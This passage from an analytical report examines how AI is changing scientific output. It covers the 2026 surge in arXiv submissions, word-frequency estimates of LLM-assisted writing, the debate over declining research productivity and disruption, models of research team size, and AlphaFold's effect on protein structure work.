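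Nee and colleagues also asked whether mathematics had grown faster than other fields. They built a synthetic control, a weighted average of 18 other arXiv sections, with weights chosen to make it follow mathematics closely through 2025. From 2022 to 2025 it stayed within 2% of the actual yearly totals. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematics had 47,127 listings, 11.9% more than the 42,113 predicted by the synthetic control. Reasonable changes to the method gave gaps between 9.6% and 14.9%. When they repeated the test on 14 other sections, none deviated as much from its prediction, relative to its earlier prediction errors, as mathematics did.

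Mathematicians had used chatbots for three years by then, so the release of ChatGPT alone does not explain the timing. The gap opened the year AI began settling well-known conjectures, which suggests AI had become useful for the mathematics as well as the writing. But researchers in the comparison fields use AI too, and the method cancels any effect all the fields share. The 11.9% therefore measures how far mathematics pulled ahead of the comparison fields, and AI's total effect on the number of mathematics papers could be larger.

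Mathematics submissions rose 33.6% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while the number of authors rose 17.2%. The number of authors with at least ten submissions rose from 107 to 289, and the most submissions by any one author rose from 20 to 44. Submissions grew in 29 of the 30 branches of mathematics.

From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to uploading two papers a month. The mathematics figures make the October record less surprising, because two a month is 16 over eight months and fewer than 0.5% of active authors had submitted even ten. Some authors will have exceeded two in a busy month, but limiting the most prolific could not offset thousands of new authors. The limit also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, as the Russian news outlet The Insider explains, so co-authors can take turns.

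Part of arXiv's growth comes from interest in AI as a subject. The Insider reports that its artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. Many of those papers would exist even if they had been written without AI. Counting errors can also look like a surge. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a post on his physics blog, Woit (2026) first counted a 73% rise in high-energy theory papers, from 659 in January 2025 to 1,137 a year later. A reader suggested that he might be counting papers by the date of their latest revision. By original submission date, the number rose 13%, from 544 to 617.

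### Detecting AI in the wording of papers

The wording of papers changed well before the number of papers did. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used this change in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* to estimate how many authors had help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They searched 1.19 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, for 379 words that could appear in a paper on any topic and had become unusually common in 2024, such as "these", "potential" and "delves".

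For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it, fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to 2025 to estimate how often the word would have appeared if nobody had used AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the line predicted 33%. If the line is right, AI helped with at least 17% of abstracts.

The true share must be higher, because some of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of papers with AI help, p the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, and r the share of assisted papers that do. The share of all papers that contain it is then

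q = (1 − β)p + βr

and solving for β gives

β = (q − p) / (r − p)

Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β. For "these", this minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Counting a single word gives a minimum well below the true share, because many assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers containing at least one word from a long list. Nearly every assisted paper will contain one, so r is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. They tried lists of different lengths, discarded those that gave noisy estimates, and kept the list with the highest minimum. By this method, 19% of papers showed AI-assisted writing in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025 alone.

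Holzwarth and colleagues extended the old trend to measure how far writing had moved away from it, not to make a forecast. Their estimate therefore depends on the extended trend being accurate, and a small error in it can change the estimate a lot when most papers would contain a listed word anyway. For the list they used to compare countries, the share of papers with at least one listed word rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. Their estimate of 68% AI use with this list implies that the trend predicted about 84% for 2025. If 90% of papers would have contained a listed word without AI, the same data would give an estimate of 50%.

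Researchers who read a lot of AI-written text may start using words that are common in it, and there is some evidence that people already do so in speech. That would make the estimate of AI use too high. If researchers instead avoid words associated with AI, the estimate would be too low. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, points out that the mix of authors also matters. Before 2023, the listed words were rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. If those countries' share of the archive grew faster than before, the trend line would be too high and the estimate too low.

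Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation used word frequencies from before AI without extrapolating them, so the test supports the algebra and provides little evidence for the extrapolation. Surveys offer better support. The researchers cite one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing.

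Software that classifies passages as human or AI-written gives a much lower figure. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. Both figures may be about right, because an author who asks a chatbot to polish a few sentences can add extra marker words without producing a passage that reads as AI-written. The 77% counts every paper with detectable help anywhere in its main text, so it doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote or whether AI did any of the research. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Country estimates for 2025 ranged from 28% in Britain to 85% in South Korea.

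*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, about 1,070 departed from their earlier trends after 2022, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But most of the other trends measured continued, including the density of technical terms and the way authors divide papers into sections. Computer science and physics did publish more papers than their earlier growth suggested. Biomedical papers also jumped in 2023, but Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this mostly to a rebound after a slow 2022. Their data stop before the surge of 2026.

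### Do researchers publish more because of AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. When they checked the model against expert labels, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

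The methods in the study include decades-old statistical tools and neural networks that analyse images, and most of these researchers were not using chatbots. Hao and colleagues call their results for the latest AI preliminary. The groups may also have differed from the start, since a large, well-funded laboratory is more likely both to try new methods and to publish often. Publishing often may by itself make a researcher more likely to count as an AI user. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a researcher with ten papers would be almost ten times as likely to have an AI paper as a researcher with one. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. That makes the comparison fairer, but these scientists could still have differed in ambition or funding in ways that publication records don't show.

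Their best-known finding about science as a whole is that AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because researchers use AI where data are plentiful. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then compared the width of the regions that samples of AI papers and other papers covered. This compares two groups of papers, one of them tiny, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. Bekkerman and colleagues found that biomedical papers became more alike after 2022, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles.

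The best evidence on chatbots and individual output is *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). The researchers inferred from the text which authors had started using AI, and compared them with similar authors who had not. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI users' output in this study rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The increases were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among authors who were not native English speakers. This pattern makes a causal effect more believable, because help with English should matter most to people who find writing in it slow.

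This still doesn't prove that using a chatbot makes researchers publish more. A researcher may start using one because three projects have just finished and need writing up, in which case output would have risen anyway. Randomly assigning who gets the tool would rule out this explanation. Nee and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 40% and improved the quality by 18%. The experiment shows that ChatGPT helps with short pieces of writing, but not that it increases the output of research papers, which take months of other work.

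The world's output of papers in 2024 was slightly below the old trend, which is a reason to doubt that the gains for individuals carry over to science as a whole. If 52% of papers in every field were written with AI help, as estimated for biomedical papers that year, and AI let their authors write 23.7% more papers, the world's output would have been about 11% higher than without AI. With a gain of 89.3%, it would have been 33% higher. The calculation is rough, because many authors used AI only to polish a few sentences and journals take time to publish what they receive. But a gain of this size for every author with AI help should have been visible by 2024, so either the gains were limited to heavier users, or selection explains part of them, or the extra manuscripts did not get past reviewers.

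### More findings or more papers per finding

The surge on arXiv is too large to be chance, but we cannot distinguish a growth break from a measurement break by counting papers. The experience of Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, shows why. In *Vibe physics* he describes using Anthropic's model Claude to write a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. He then looked for problems that suited Claude, and built a toolkit for exact calculations that also applied well outside physics. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, this led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. Under arXiv's new limit, he would need a year and a half to upload them all himself.

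Some of this is clearly new knowledge. The toolkit computed 30 difficult integrals in particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. But in *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) found that the connections Claude made to other fields were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. An ecologist warned him that colleagues would probably be unimpressed by one result, then helped him turn it into a better model. Either version would add one paper to the count. Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in physics, but says he tended to agree with it in unfamiliar fields.

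There are signs across science that the average paper now contains less. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing tended to accompany better research before chatbots, but weaker research among AI-assisted manuscripts. According to The Insider, moderators at arXiv report more thin papers on narrow topics and more studies split into several parts. *AI linked to explosion of low-quality biomedical research papers* (Naddaf, 2025) describes hundreds of studies that seem to follow a template, each reporting a correlation between a complex illness and a single variable in a public data set.

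The most likely explanation for arXiv is therefore both a growth break and a measurement break. Mathematics has other evidence of a growth break, because AI has settled conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. The thin and divided papers suggest a measurement break as well. Nobody has a count of confirmed findings, so there is no good way to estimate how much of arXiv's 63% excess is new knowledge. The case for a growth break in the literature as a whole is still weak, since it rests on 2025 alone.

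### The pressure on reviewers

A large increase in manuscripts may not increase published articles by as much, because somebody has to check the manuscripts first. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention. arXiv is in roughly this position after its submissions doubled in two years. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

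Some errors already get past reviewers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent source in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates are too low to show that most of the new papers are worthless, but reviewers are missing more of these errors even though checking that a reference exists is one of the easiest things they can do.

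AI can take over some of the checking. One of Schwartz's projects, an AI data editor, examined the replication files that economists had supplied with 4,452 papers. Judging whether a result is worth publishing is harder to hand over, and Schwartz says that Claude cannot be trusted to decide what is interesting. While people still make that judgement, reviewing is a bottleneck task for journals, so a forecast of journal output depends partly on how many papers editors and reviewers can handle. This bottleneck may be one reason preprints broke from their trend so much more clearly than published articles did.

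## How much effort, teamwork and training each advance takes

Paper counts show how much researchers publish, but not how much work each advance took. The estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years comes from an attempt to measure this work, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in its final form in 2020. They divide the growth of some result by the effort behind it:

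research productivity = growth rate of the result / effective researchers

The result of research can be measured as the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of a crop or the productivity of a whole economy. Many models of economic growth assumed that research productivity is constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could keep that measure growing at the same percentage rate forever, and twice as many would double the rate.

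Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the average income of graduates. A laboratory that spends $20 million when graduates earn $100,000 has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs 120 people and spends the rest of the money on equipment.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed close to 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

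For the US economy, research productivity is growth in total factor productivity (TFP) per unit of research effort, where TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, while TFP growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average. The trend varies widely in the other cases. Research productivity halved every 7 years on one measure of corn research and every 116 years on one measure of cancer research, and it rose on one measure of cotton research.

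### Extending the trend to 2040

If research productivity in the United States keeps halving every 13 years, the country will need 2^(14/13), or 2.1, times as much research effort in 2040 as in 2026 to keep the economy's productivity growing at the same rate. Chipmakers, whose research productivity halved about every ten years, would need 2.6 times as much to keep up Moore's law.

The first of these forecasts depends heavily on which decades it uses. From the 1980s to the 2000s, US research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.7, less than half the long-run rate of decline. Based on those decades alone, effort would have to rise by about 40% by 2040, rather than double.

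The decline may also depend on progress more than on time. Bloom and colleagues discuss a model in which each improvement makes the next one harder:

research productivity = α × A^(−β)

Here A is the level reached so far, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. β is an estimated 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for chips. Research productivity fell faster in chips because chips improved much faster, even though each percentage gain made the next only slightly harder.

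In this model, progress makes further research harder, so research productivity falls more slowly if effort stops growing and progress slows. With constant effort, a growth rate of g falls to g / (1 + βgt) after t years. US productivity growth of 1.5% a year would drop to about 0.9% by 2040. If research productivity instead kept halving every 13 years, growth would drop to 0.7%.

### Disputes over output and effort

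Whether research productivity has fallen depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the result by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues pointed out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they study percentage growth because rising living standards depend on it. The reply is fair, but it means their trend shows percentage growth getting harder, a narrower claim than their title suggests.

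TFP is also a poor measure of discovery. Guzey and colleagues note that US TFP fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions, regulation and badly run firms can lower TFP without any change in research. Other measures of output can move in the opposite direction. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports a calculation that papers per researcher roughly doubled from 1996 to 2023. If research productivity had halved every 13 years, it would have fallen to about a quarter over the same period.

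Patents offer a more direct count of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to all US firms with employees and found that patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. The ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, the group that Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level estimates. Fort and colleagues also found that patents grew less than proportionally with a firm's research spending, but that the gain from a 10% increase in spending rose from about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period to 4.8% at the end.

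Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find. But a firm's patents predicted its growth about as well at the end of the period as at the start, so a general fall in patent quality is unlikely. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that the problem lies in markets, where inventive firms no longer take customers from weaker rivals as easily as they once did. If so, AI could produce many more inventions without raising economic growth nearly as much.

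The measure of effort is uncertain too. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold rise if they count only the share of each firm's research that matches its share of semiconductor patents, and a 347-fold rise if they count only Intel, which was tiny in 1971. Dividing research spending by wages should adjust for talent, since weaker researchers earn less, but Guzey and colleagues argue that pay varies far less than ability. They show that four assumptions, including a fall in average talent, could turn the 18-fold rise in effort into a fall by half. They don't believe this happened, and it is unlikely. It is much more certain that effort on chips rose than how much it rose.

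New fields could also offset the decline within old ones, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues respond with the figures for the whole economy, which include new industries but rely on TFP. They concede that the search for new kinds of product could be as productive as ever if nearly all the added research went into improving existing products, but they consider this unlikely.

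Clancy reviewed the debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable agreement about what the data show. The main dispute is over why growth has required more research. A forecaster can use the past trend to estimate how much research would keep growth steady if research were still done the old way, but the trend doesn't show whether discovery or the use of discoveries is holding growth back.

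### The burden of knowledge

In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that one reason for the decline is the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. They can train for longer, which delays their first achievement, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest, which makes teams larger. In records of inventors, Jones found that age at first patent and team size both rose over time.

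Other evidence also suggests that advances are taking more effort. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites a doubling in the number of experiments per publication. A study of 308,000 US patents from 1977 to 2006 found that accumulated knowledge made innovation harder overall.

Both trends could have other causes. Teams may have grown partly because email made it easier to work with people elsewhere, and inventors may start later because employers demand more degrees. The cause matters for a forecast. If researchers start late because they have so much to learn, a tool that reduces what they need to learn could reverse the trend, but it would do little if they start late because employers require doctorates.

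### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

A growing burden of knowledge might also make it harder to overturn old ideas. Researchers measure this with a disruption index, which is based on later citations. For a given paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

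The index, D, is 1 if all the later papers counted cite the paper but not the work it built on, and −1 if they all cite both. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the earlier work, D is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and the large majority found a decline. In one study of 41 million papers, the share with a disruption index above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the list's five authors, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so the list provides less independent support for a decline than its length suggests.

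Critics argue that the decline comes from flaws in the data. Holst and colleagues pointed to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, j and k are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. If older papers are more likely to lack recorded references, average disruption will seem to fall as the records improve. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the critics' own data and regression still show a significant decline, about as large as the gap in disruption between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

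Petersen and colleagues studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after statistical controls, the trend was no larger than noise. Controls matter because a longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which tends to lower the paper's score. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1990 and that Petersen's team left out papers with fewer than ten references. But if the steepest decline ended by 1990, there is less reason to extend it to 2040.

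Some studies don't rely on citations. One used the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. The decline in patents' disruptiveness is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of citation data, but this doesn't show whether the same is true for papers.

The number of highly disruptive papers has stayed about the same for six decades, though their share has fallen. So the average disruptiveness of papers may have fallen mainly because researchers publish so many more ordinary ones. If AI adds many more ordinary papers, it will lower the average even if breakthroughs arrive as often as before.

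### When AI supplies effort or replaces learning

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, so a laboratory that moves half its budget from salaries to AI keeps the same number of effective researchers. Its research productivity rises only if AI gets more done than the salaried staff did for the same money.

Even a huge increase in effort could raise growth only briefly. If AI made research effort ten times as large in 2026 and effort then stayed at that level, productivity growth in the model with β at 3.4 would jump from 1.5% to 15% a year but fall back to 1.8% by 2040. Productivity in 2040 would still be 85% higher than in 2026, compared with 23% higher if growth had stayed at 1.5%. This calculation assumes AI can do every part of research, so it probably overstates the initial jump.

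Computers are a precedent for AI in research. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, classified more than 3 million papers and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Among the most cited 1% of papers, that share rose by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. They link this acceleration to cheap computing. Yet US research productivity rose only slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, then resumed its fall. Computers changed how researchers worked without ending that decline, although people still did far more of the thinking with computers than they do with AI.

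AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study that found strongly correlated errors in chemistry and physics among leading models from four companies. A thousand copies of similar models may explore far fewer directions than a thousand people with different training.

AI might reduce the burden of knowledge by letting researchers use results they have not spent years learning. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI became project leaders earlier, but the adopters may have differed from other scientists from the start, a caveat that also applies to their publication figures. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Both groups learned the same amount on average, but people who asked the model for solutions covered more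 material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

If students use AI to skip learning their subject, they may publish sooner without reaching the research frontier any sooner. Age at first publication would then fall, but it would no longer indicate how long students take to master the subject.

### Teams that grow and then shrink

AI could make research teams larger or smaller. It makes each project cheaper, so a laboratory can take on more work, but it also does some of the work people used to do. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) combines these effects in a model where teams grow at first and may later shrink.

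Each laboratory in the model has a leader with a fixed amount of judgement, and team members and AI carry out the tasks. Output rises with the amount of work done, raised to a power b between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of work adds less than the one before. Let s be the share of tasks that AI does, and r the cost of an AI task relative to a human one. The cost of a unit of work, relative to doing it all with people, is

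c = 1 − (1 − r)s

The laboratory expands until more work is no longer worth its cost, which makes the number of team members proportional to

(1 − s) × c^(−1/(1−b))

The first factor shrinks as AI takes over tasks, and the second grows as work gets cheaper. The table shows the result for a laboratory that starts with a leader and ten other members, with Fourie's benchmark values of b = 0.6 and r = 0.1.

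| Share of tasks AI does | Work done (start = 1) | Team members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 22 |
| 80% | 24 | 48 |
| 93% | 93 | 65 |
| 98% | 209 | 42 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The team shrinks only once AI does about 93% of the tasks. In fields where people must always do more than about 7% of the tasks, the team keeps growing towards a limit. By Fourie's rough measure of how much physical work each field involves, only seven of 30 fields fall below that 7% threshold, including algebra, theoretical computer science and statistics. The model holds wages fixed and assumes that a laboratory can find worthwhile uses for dozens of times as much work, so the sixfold growth in the table is hard to take literally.

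Fourie dates the peak using the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Fourie's median estimate is that the peak comes when AI can do 91% of research tasks. If the typical task takes a person eight hours, that would require a horizon of about 80 hours. Fourie projects the growth in time horizons since 2023 forward and varies the uncertain assumptions. For fields where AI could eventually do every task, the median peak is early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI immediately and mid-2028 if adoption takes six months to two years. The 90% intervals together run from mid-2026 to mid-2029. If some tasks never go to AI, the range extends into early 2030, and there is only about a 50% chance of any peak.

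A forecast that one trend will reverse depends on another trend continuing. It also assumes that progress on software tasks will carry over to research. The order in which fields peak is safer to predict than the dates, because it does not depend on how fast AI improves.

Fourie found no sign of the first stage, in which teams should grow faster where the work is less physical. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints through December 2025, and a provisional extension to June 2026 gave the same result. The test may have come too early, because in a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used AI agents to write code, and most of the growth in use had begun in late December.

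### Do stronger breakthroughs run out sooner?

Fourie treats each laboratory separately, so one laboratory's work never makes another's less valuable. Lu and colleagues argued in October 2026 that this kind of crowding is serious in computer science. They say a breakthrough draws researchers towards the same approach, leaving fewer different ideas to combine into the next breakthrough. In their view, stronger breakthroughs attract more researchers and run out of ideas sooner.

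One study analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counted as live once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and stopped counting after three years below that level. The study then took the number of live ideas after each breakthrough and fitted a curve that levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling rose after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each time, the number of live ideas later fell short of the ceiling, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since 2022 the number has started to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling.

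Lu and colleagues identified 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of them were into AI. They also found the same cycle of ideas in structural biology after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The evidence that ideas are running out is weaker. Three breakthroughs are too few to establish a pattern, and Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim. Counting nouns is also a crude way to measure ideas, especially now that chatbots have changed how researchers write. If chatbots lead researchers to use the same vocabulary, the number of different nouns could fall even if the number of ideas does not.

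If Lu and colleagues are right, Fourie's teams might grow much less. Crowding would make extra work less valuable, which a lower b can roughly represent. With b at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the laboratory in the table would peak at about 17 members instead of 65, when AI did 83% of the tasks. Bloom and colleagues' β would also be too low for a period when AI makes everyone pursue the same ideas.

### What would show a break

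None of these trends has clearly broken yet. Lu and colleagues mention a recent boost to research productivity from language models, but the studies they cite concern the number of papers and the spread of AI in writing. Research productivity would break from its trend only if results grew faster than spending on people and computing can explain. Bloom and colleagues average TFP growth over whole decades, so a break that began in 2026 might not be clear in their series until well into the 2030s. A break could appear sooner in chip density or crop yields, because they depend less on the state of the economy.

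The forecast about team size should be testable sooner. Fourie plans to examine algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science, with data through the end of 2029. If AI has taken over enough tasks by then and the number of authors per paper has not peaked, the forecast will have failed. Nee and colleagues found that mathematics submissions grew about twice as fast as the number of authors in 2026. Teams may have shrunk, or the same teams may have written more papers. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that one mathematician can achieve a great deal with AI, but not that the average team has shrunk.

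The best evidence of how much training an advance takes would be the age at which researchers first produce work that others confirm and build on, because a first paper is now too easy to write. Disruption will take longest to judge because researchers often wait five years for citations to accumulate. They cannot score papers from 2026 this way until 2031.

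## From protein structures to new drugs

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and good records exist for both the early research and the final approvals. In 2021 AI suddenly improved one of the early steps, so drug research offers a test of how much a gain at the start of a long process affects the final results.

That step is working out the shape of a protein. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and they fold into complicated three-dimensional shapes. Most drugs attach to a protein and change what it does, so chemists who know its shape can look for a molecule that fits. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

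### Counting protein structures

Researchers deposit the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* gives 69,486 entries at the end of 2010 and 172,815 at the end of 2020. The 2020 entries covered only 64,559 different proteins by RCSB PDB's count, partly because laboratories often solve the same protein again with a different molecule attached. Biologists already knew the amino acid sequences of almost 220 million proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2022).

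Sequences are cheap to obtain, so biologists had long wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest on newly solved structures. A score of 90 out of 100 is considered about as accurate as an experiment. From 2006 to 2016 the best scores stayed between 30 and 40, so a forecaster extending that trend would have expected about 40 in 2020. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Extending the jump from 2016 to 2018 would have given a much closer forecast of about 80, but the forecaster would have had to give one new result more weight than a decade of older ones.

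DeepMind released its first few hundred thousand predicted structures in July 2021 and had published more than 200 million a year later. If we added these to the experimental structures, the total would rise more than 1,200-fold between 2020 and 2022. This would be a measurement break, because an entry would no longer stand for an experiment. The number of predictions depends mostly on how many protein sequences biologists have listed. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* describe an update that matched the database to a newer list. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* that this update was several years overdue. It added 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million, leaving 241 million, but the removals did not reduce what anyone knew about proteins. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that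 the database has since gained millions of entries of a different kind, each a predicted complex of several proteins.

A prediction also gives different information from an experiment. AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a protein in its default state, while an experimenter can capture it attached to a particular drug. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

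The share of a fixed set of proteins that the structures cover is a more informative measure. Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, found that AlphaFold's predictions raised coverage of human proteins from 48% to as much as 76%. The 48% includes models that researchers had built from similar known structures. By this measure, AlphaFold increased coverage by a factor of up to about 1.6, which is a large gain for one year but far less than 1,200.

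The number of experimental structures released annually grew 4.5% a year from 2010 to 2019. At that rate, laboratories would have released about 14,900 in 2025. They released 15,730, or 5% more. The forecast depends on the baseline, because releases jumped 22% in 2020, when many laboratories were studying the coronavirus. A forecast that uses growth from 2010 to 2020 and starts from the 2020 total gives 18,800 for 2025, which is too high. Neither comparison is evidence that AlphaFold caused a boom in experiments, but experimenters clearly kept working.

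Hill and Stein reached the same conclusion with more carefully filtered data. After removing near-duplicate deposits and coronavirus structures, they found almost no change in the rate at which researchers deposited new structures up to early 2024. Leading journals kept publishing new structures, and researchers barely shifted towards the proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly.

But researchers did start using AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. In the most common method, they grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. The last step is easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, proteins with no similar known structure were about 40 percentage points less likely to be solved this way than other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the starting structures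 reported for such proteins came from AlphaFold. Researchers still have to grow the crystals and collect the data, which may be why a faster final step has not noticeably raised the total number of structures solved.

### What changed for researchers who used AlphaFold

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, studied scientists who adopted AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind supported the project, but the lab kept full control of the method and the report. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) used data on publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures from 2018 to early 2025. They counted researchers as users from the first time they cited AlphaFold 2 or work that builds on it. They matched these users with other structural biologists who had a similar location, field and record of publications and citations.

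Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose users went from 1 structure a year to 1.6, while the matched group went from 1 to 1.1. The users' output would probably have risen 10% anyway, so the estimated effect is 1.6/1.1, a 45% increase. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not the effect of anything else that changed for users around the time they adopted AlphaFold.

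The table shows how users changed relative to the matched researchers. A "new fold" is an overall shape unlike that of any earlier structure in the archive.

| Outcome | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited | +45.3% | +26.8% |
| First structures of a protein | +48.8% | +44.3% |
| Odds of depositing a new fold | +52.7% | +44.5% |
| Structures linked to a disease | more than doubled | +39.2% |
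| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations from patents | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations from clinical articles | no clear change | no clear change |

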